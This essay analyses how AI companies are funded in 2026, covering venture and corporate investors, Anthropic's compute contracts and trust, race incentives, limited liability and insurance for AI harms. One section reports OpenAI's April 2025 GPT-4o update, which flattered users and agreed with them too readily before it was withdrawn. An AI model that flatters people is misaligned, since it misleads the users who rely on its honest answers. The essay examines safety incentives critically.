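American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and AI companies took almost 83% of it (Didymus, 2026, *AI takes 83% of US venture investment*). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks received 73.2% of the $267.2 billion raised in the first quarter, Stanford and colleagues report. The remaining deals, roughly 4,600, averaged about $16 million each, and OpenAI's $122 billion round was almost 8,000 times that size.

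A theory about ten-year venture funds could easily fit the $16 million deals and not the $122 billion one.

### Three kinds of AI company

An application startup sells a product, such as the coding tool Cursor or the legal assistant Harvey, that relies mainly on other companies' AI models. A new research lab trains its own models and has little or no revenue. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sells access to some of the most capable models.

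| | Application startups | New research labs | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investors | Ten-year venture funds | Venture funds, chipmakers and cloud companies | Corporations, sovereign funds and large asset managers, with some venture funds |
| Likely exit | Sale to a larger company | Sale, or a licensing-and-hiring deal | Stock-market listing or a giant merger |
| Founder control | Shared with investors | Often very strong | Depends on the company's charter |
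| Founder's access to cash | Salary, and early share sales at a few companies | Job offers from larger companies, and some share sales | Large share sales, before or after a listing |

Application startups are closest to the companies that Broughman and Wansley had in mind. In the third quarter of 2026, 25 leading venture firms took part in 73 rounds totaling $5.2 billion for startups that sell AI applications to businesses, according to figures in Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). Three companies took 57% of the money, and the others averaged about $32 million each. The same firms took part in only seven rounds for companies that build models, but those rounds averaged almost $700 million.

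Founders of new research labs can get unusual power because investors are paying mainly for the founders themselves. Mira Murati, the former OpenAI executive who founded Thinking Machines, reportedly has one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The licensing-and-hiring deals showed that such founders also have less to lose than most.

Frontier developers need more money than most venture funds can supply. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic listed its shares in November, SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

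### Where the ten-year deadline matters less

Corporate investors took part in only 21.1% of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested, according to Stanford and colleagues. For AI deals alone, the share of money was 87.9%, according to Huxiu. Both figures count the full value of any round a corporation joined, so they overstate what corporations invested. For example, Anthropic's $65 billion round in May counts in full, although the parts led by Google and Amazon came to $15 billion.

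Even so, corporations are investing heavily in AI companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, put more than $40 billion into them in the first four months of the year. It has no LPs expecting their money back in year ten, and its chief executive doesn't earn carried interest on each investment. A sovereign fund can also hold shares for decades. The first half of the argument's third premise, that a limited fund life leads investors to press their taste for risk on founders, doesn't apply to companies with owners like these.

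The second half of the argument, the need for follow-on rounds, still applies. In *Can Nvidia keep writing AI's checks without Jensen Huang?*, Thorne (2026) describes Nvidia as the AI industry's biggest source of capital and reports that a leadership vacuum and federal investigations threaten that role. A startup that depends on one rich corporation has no fund deadline, but it could lose its next round for reasons unrelated to its own progress.

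Venture funds that backed the most successful AI companies have had little reason to worry about the deadline for returning their investors' money. Anthropic went public five years after its founding, and SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor when its maker was four years old. The deadline is mostly a problem for funds that hold stakes in the many older unicorns that still haven't gone public or been sold.

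Very large AI investments also weaken the assumption that investors are diversified. In the report by Stanford and colleagues, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan describes some GPs as holding concentrated positions in a few frontier companies, much like investors in infrastructure. A GP with a quarter of its fund in one company can't ignore the chance that the company fails, and may therefore be more cautious than the theory predicts, at least if the fund is already in profit.

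The argument fits application startups better, partly because investors now pay so much for them. The median AI company raising a Series A in 2026 had a pre-money valuation of $83 million, compared with $44 million for other companies. Suppose an AI startup raises $20 million at the $83 million valuation and then gets a $50 million offer. If there are no earlier investors, the new ones would get their $20 million back but make no profit, so they have reason to hold out for more. The founders and employees would share the remaining $30 million, which gives the founders reason to sell. AI companies also raise new rounds more often than they used to, and they need fast growth to justify each valuation.

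### Selling below cost

An application startup usually pays a model developer each time a customer uses its product. If a customer pays $20 a month and costs $30 to serve, the company loses $120 million a year on a million such customers. That can still be a good bet, because the company would make $60 million a year if the cost per customer halved.

Windsurf, a coding startup, seems to have made this bet. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that its product had cost more to run than customers paid for it. Windsurf needed to offer the newest models to keep up with Cursor, and it bought some of them from Anthropic, which sold its own coding tool. Investors' money let Windsurf bear the losses, but competition better explains why it accepted them. Its founders also left for Google that year, before the money ran out.

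A company can also set a price too low by mistake. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Altman had chosen the price and thought it would be profitable, so the loss can be explained without pressure from investors or rivals.

### Buying computing power before the revenue arrives

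AI developers have to reserve chips and data centres long before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year later, this spending had fallen to 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the reserved capacity.

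The same arrangement has the opposite effect if sales fall. The half-year computing bill was about $9 billion, or 55% of revenue. If that bill were entirely fixed and revenue dropped by a fifth, it would take up 69% of revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. It has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, and the Amazon contract runs until April 2036. Leases from the chip company Broadcom add $161.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Published totals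 range from $417 billion (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), probably because they count different contracts.

Some of Anthropic's funding terms reward growth directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's funding depends on the delivery of computing capacity. Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note that was never repaid or converted would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

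Unlike an ordinary venture fund, an investor that is also a supplier profits directly from what the startup buys. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab that agrees to buy $100 billion of computing power, on which the cloud company makes a 30% profit. If the lab pays for everything and then fails, the cloud company loses its $10 billion investment but has earned $30 billion from the contract. It would therefore like the lab to buy more computing power than the other shareholders would choose. This incentive is limited because the cloud company has to build data centres that it may struggle to fill if the lab can't pay.

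Amazon, Google and Microsoft help sell Anthropic's models too. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Outsiders can't easily trace all these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen business and ownership ties, only four of which both sides had named.

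Competition and the founders' belief in rapid progress explain Anthropic's gamble on chips better than funding terms or pressure from suppliers do. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it was not buying chips to survive until its next round. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research.

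The founders have also shown some caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for very fast growth and the growth came a year late. He gave this as a reason to buy less than the most optimistic forecast would justify.

### Turning down a buyer

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, but Sutskever refused, according to CNBC. Investors had recently valued the company at a reported $32 billion, though it had no product. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross.

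Nothing suggests that investors blocked the sale, and they would probably have disagreed about it. A sale at $32 billion would have brought little or no profit to those who had bought shares at that price, but several times their money to those who had invested in 2024, when the valuation was about $5 billion. Sutskever said at the time that the company wanted to see its work through. Selling would have been the obvious choice for a founder who cared mainly about money and disliked risk even moderately, so Sutskever probably turned it down because of his beliefs or other goals.

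Cursor's makers took a similar risk and did very well. CNBC reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had approached them about an acquisition before it turned to Windsurf. The company stayed independent, investors valued it at $9.9 billion that June, and SpaceX agreed a year later to buy it for $60 billion in shares. Founders who refuse an offer and later fail get much less attention, so this case doesn't show that refusing is usually wise.

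### Releasing a model too early

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company had no test for flattery, and it later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

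The mistake resembles a startup's reliance on a milestone that investors can easily measure. Click data from customers is more persuasive than a tester's vague discomfort. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention investors, and a public company or a government laboratory could make the same mistake.

The evidence about competition is better. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed the race with other labs. OpenAI also revised its written safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But rapid growth also helps a company raise money, so the influence of rivals is hard to separate completely from that of investors.

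### Why a lab that is behind gambles

A company that is losing a contest has a reason to seek variance regardless of who owns it. Suppose two labs will release models on the same day. The lab with the better model will win a market worth $100 billion, and the other will earn nothing. The leader's model will score 100 on the tests customers care about. The trailing lab can choose a safe plan that guarantees a score of 90, or a risky plan with a 40% chance of scoring 110 and a 60% chance of scoring 60.

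The risky plan scores only 80 on average, but it wins 40% of the time, while the safe plan always loses. Even a cautious founder or a sovereign fund that could wait indefinitely would choose the risky plan.

The leader may then have to gamble as well. If it keeps its certain score of 100, it wins 60% of the time. If it switches to a plan with an even chance of scoring 85 or 115, it wins 80% of the time, because 115 always wins and 85 wins whenever the other lab's gamble fails. A leader that could score 120 for certain should play safe, because it would always win.

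Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral's *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (2007) models this kind of contest between firms that choose how variable their progress is but not how fast it is on average. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under an additional condition, both firms take risks when the contest is close. Cabral had earlier found conditions under which the leader in a research race picks the safer technology and the follower the riskier one.

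The result depends on second place being worth little, as it does in any winner-take-most market. In this example, that means less than $40 billion. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Investors seem to have expected the runner-up to be valuable too, although they may have thought that one company would win nearly everything without knowing which. In that case, the two companies could have similar prices now and very different values later.

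The leading labs behave as though slowing down alone would hurt them. Huxiu reports that the heads of two of them called in September for frontier development to slow. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would adopt most of its proposed measures for slowing down only if the rest of the industry did too. Longer-lived funds wouldn't solve this coordination problem.

### Losses that fall on other people

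Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they normally don't owe anything more if the company can't pay its debts. This limited liability lets people invest in a company without risking their homes. It also means that the owners can ignore any costs of a disaster beyond what the company is worth.

Suppose a lab worth $10 billion could release a model now or test it for another three months. Releasing early would add $500 million to the lab's value but create a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm. The victims could collect at most $10.5 billion, which is all the company would have. The shareholders' average loss from the accident is therefore $105 million, and they come out $395 million ahead by releasing early. The average harm is $2 billion, so society comes out $1.5 billion behind. If the accident would do $400 billion of harm, the shareholders would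 still come out $395 million ahead.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful.

A founder's dislike of risk can protect outsiders in this situation, but side benefits from investors can remove that protection. Suppose the founder owns 20% of the lab, has $0.5 million of other wealth and has a relative risk aversion of 1. An early release would raise the value of the founder's shares from $2 billion to $2.1 billion, with a 1% chance of reducing it to nothing. The founder would rather wait, because a 1% chance of losing almost everything outweighs a likely gain of $100 million. But if the founder first sold $20 million of shares, only 1% of the stake, they would prefer the early release. The sale makes the founder safer and suits the investors, but it exposes everyone else to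 an extra 1% chance of disaster.

The example also suggests that limited liability distorts decisions more at small labs than at the largest developers. A company worth $965 billion could in principle pay for $200 billion of harm, so its shareholders have more reason than a small lab's to prevent that harm. Even a company of that size would not bear the full cost of a disaster that exceeded its value, or of harm that nobody could prove in court.

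### Have investors changed a safety decision?

There is little direct evidence that investors have made an AI company take a specific risk with other people's safety. The best-known dispute between investors and a safety-minded board was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, almost all employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it followed a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

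Investors have clearly influenced how OpenAI governs itself. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to a funding deal of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October. Up to $20 billion therefore depended on removing limits that the old structure placed on investors, but the deal didn't tie money to skipping a test or releasing a particular model.

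The outcome was also less favourable to investors than it might have been. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that investors have no effect. Investors can speak to founders privately, and a founder who knows what the next investor wants can act on it without being told. Most of investors' influence may come through budgets and revenue targets, long before anyone has to decide whether a model is safe.

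### Charters and trusts

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets a board pursue its mission alongside profit. The form gives directors a defence if shareholders complain about a costly delay, but it doesn't require them to delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike, so members of the public whom the company puts at risk can't.

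Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors would pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public-benefit duties. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, which matters most to a company that needs to do so often.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help enforce those duties. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic said the Trust provides a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

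This arrangement protects the company from its investors fairly well. The strategic partners hold mainly non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The arrangement is less effective against the founders, who have 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a share of their own. Mowshowitz points out that they can also overrule the Trust with the employees' support, and he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

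The Trust's value therefore depends on who is pushing the company to take risks. If investors were pressing reluctant founders, a board that investors can't replace would be a strong remedy. If the founders themselves want to move quickly, or believe that a less careful rival will win if they don't, the board has a much harder job. Its members would have to overrule people they respect, at great cost to the company, using technical evidence that those people largely control.

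### A lab without products

SSI tries to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing. Its founders said in 2024 that the company would have one goal and one product, and that its business model would insulate safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". A lab with no customers has no reason to rush out an update when a rival releases one, and it can't lose money on subscriptions.

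But SSI has no revenue, so it depends entirely on investors. It raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its earlier backers include ordinary venture funds and companies that sell computing power. Investors can't judge its progress from sales, and they may be less patient if another lab reaches the goal first. The founders can keep their promise only if they can raise more money when they need it, though the several billion dollars they have in the bank should last a while.

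Staying out of the market removes one reason to release a model too early, but it could also make the eventual release more dangerous. By selling weaker models first, a company learns how they fail when millions of people use them. Without that experience, it may know less about the model it eventually releases. Sutskever acknowledged something like this to Patel in November 2025, saying that SSI might change its plan because there is value in letting the world see powerful AI.

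### Liability and insurance

A rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause works whether the risk comes from investors, founders or rivals. Limited liability weakens it, but compulsory insurance could restore much of its effect. If the $10 billion lab in the example had to insure itself for $50 billion, a fair premium for the early release would be 1% of that, or $500 million, which is as much as the lab would gain from releasing early. Since its shareholders would still bear some risk, the lab would do better to finish the tests.

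Such policies barely exist. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, a figure one person disputed, and that insurers were reluctant to offer enough to cover the largest claims. At the same 1%, the fair premium on $300 million would be $3 million, too little to change the lab's decision. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of an AI disaster. They also worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

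In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to deal with the missing insurance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add damages for the larger harm the company risked. Companies would then pay for some of the danger while they still had the money. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and some dangerous systems might not cause a smaller accident first.

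Ordinary lawsuits can already cost AI companies a lot. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. Authors could identify their books and show that the company had copied them, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made slightly easier would have far more trouble proving who was responsible.

Approval before release protects patients from many untested drugs, and it doesn't require anyone to prove who caused an accident. If AI models needed approval, a trailing lab couldn't get ahead by skipping the tests, however much its founders and investors wanted to. The process could still fail if the tests missed the most important dangers, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. The Trump administration has favoured voluntary coordination with AI companies over licensing, according to the policy summary in the report by Stanford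 and colleagues.
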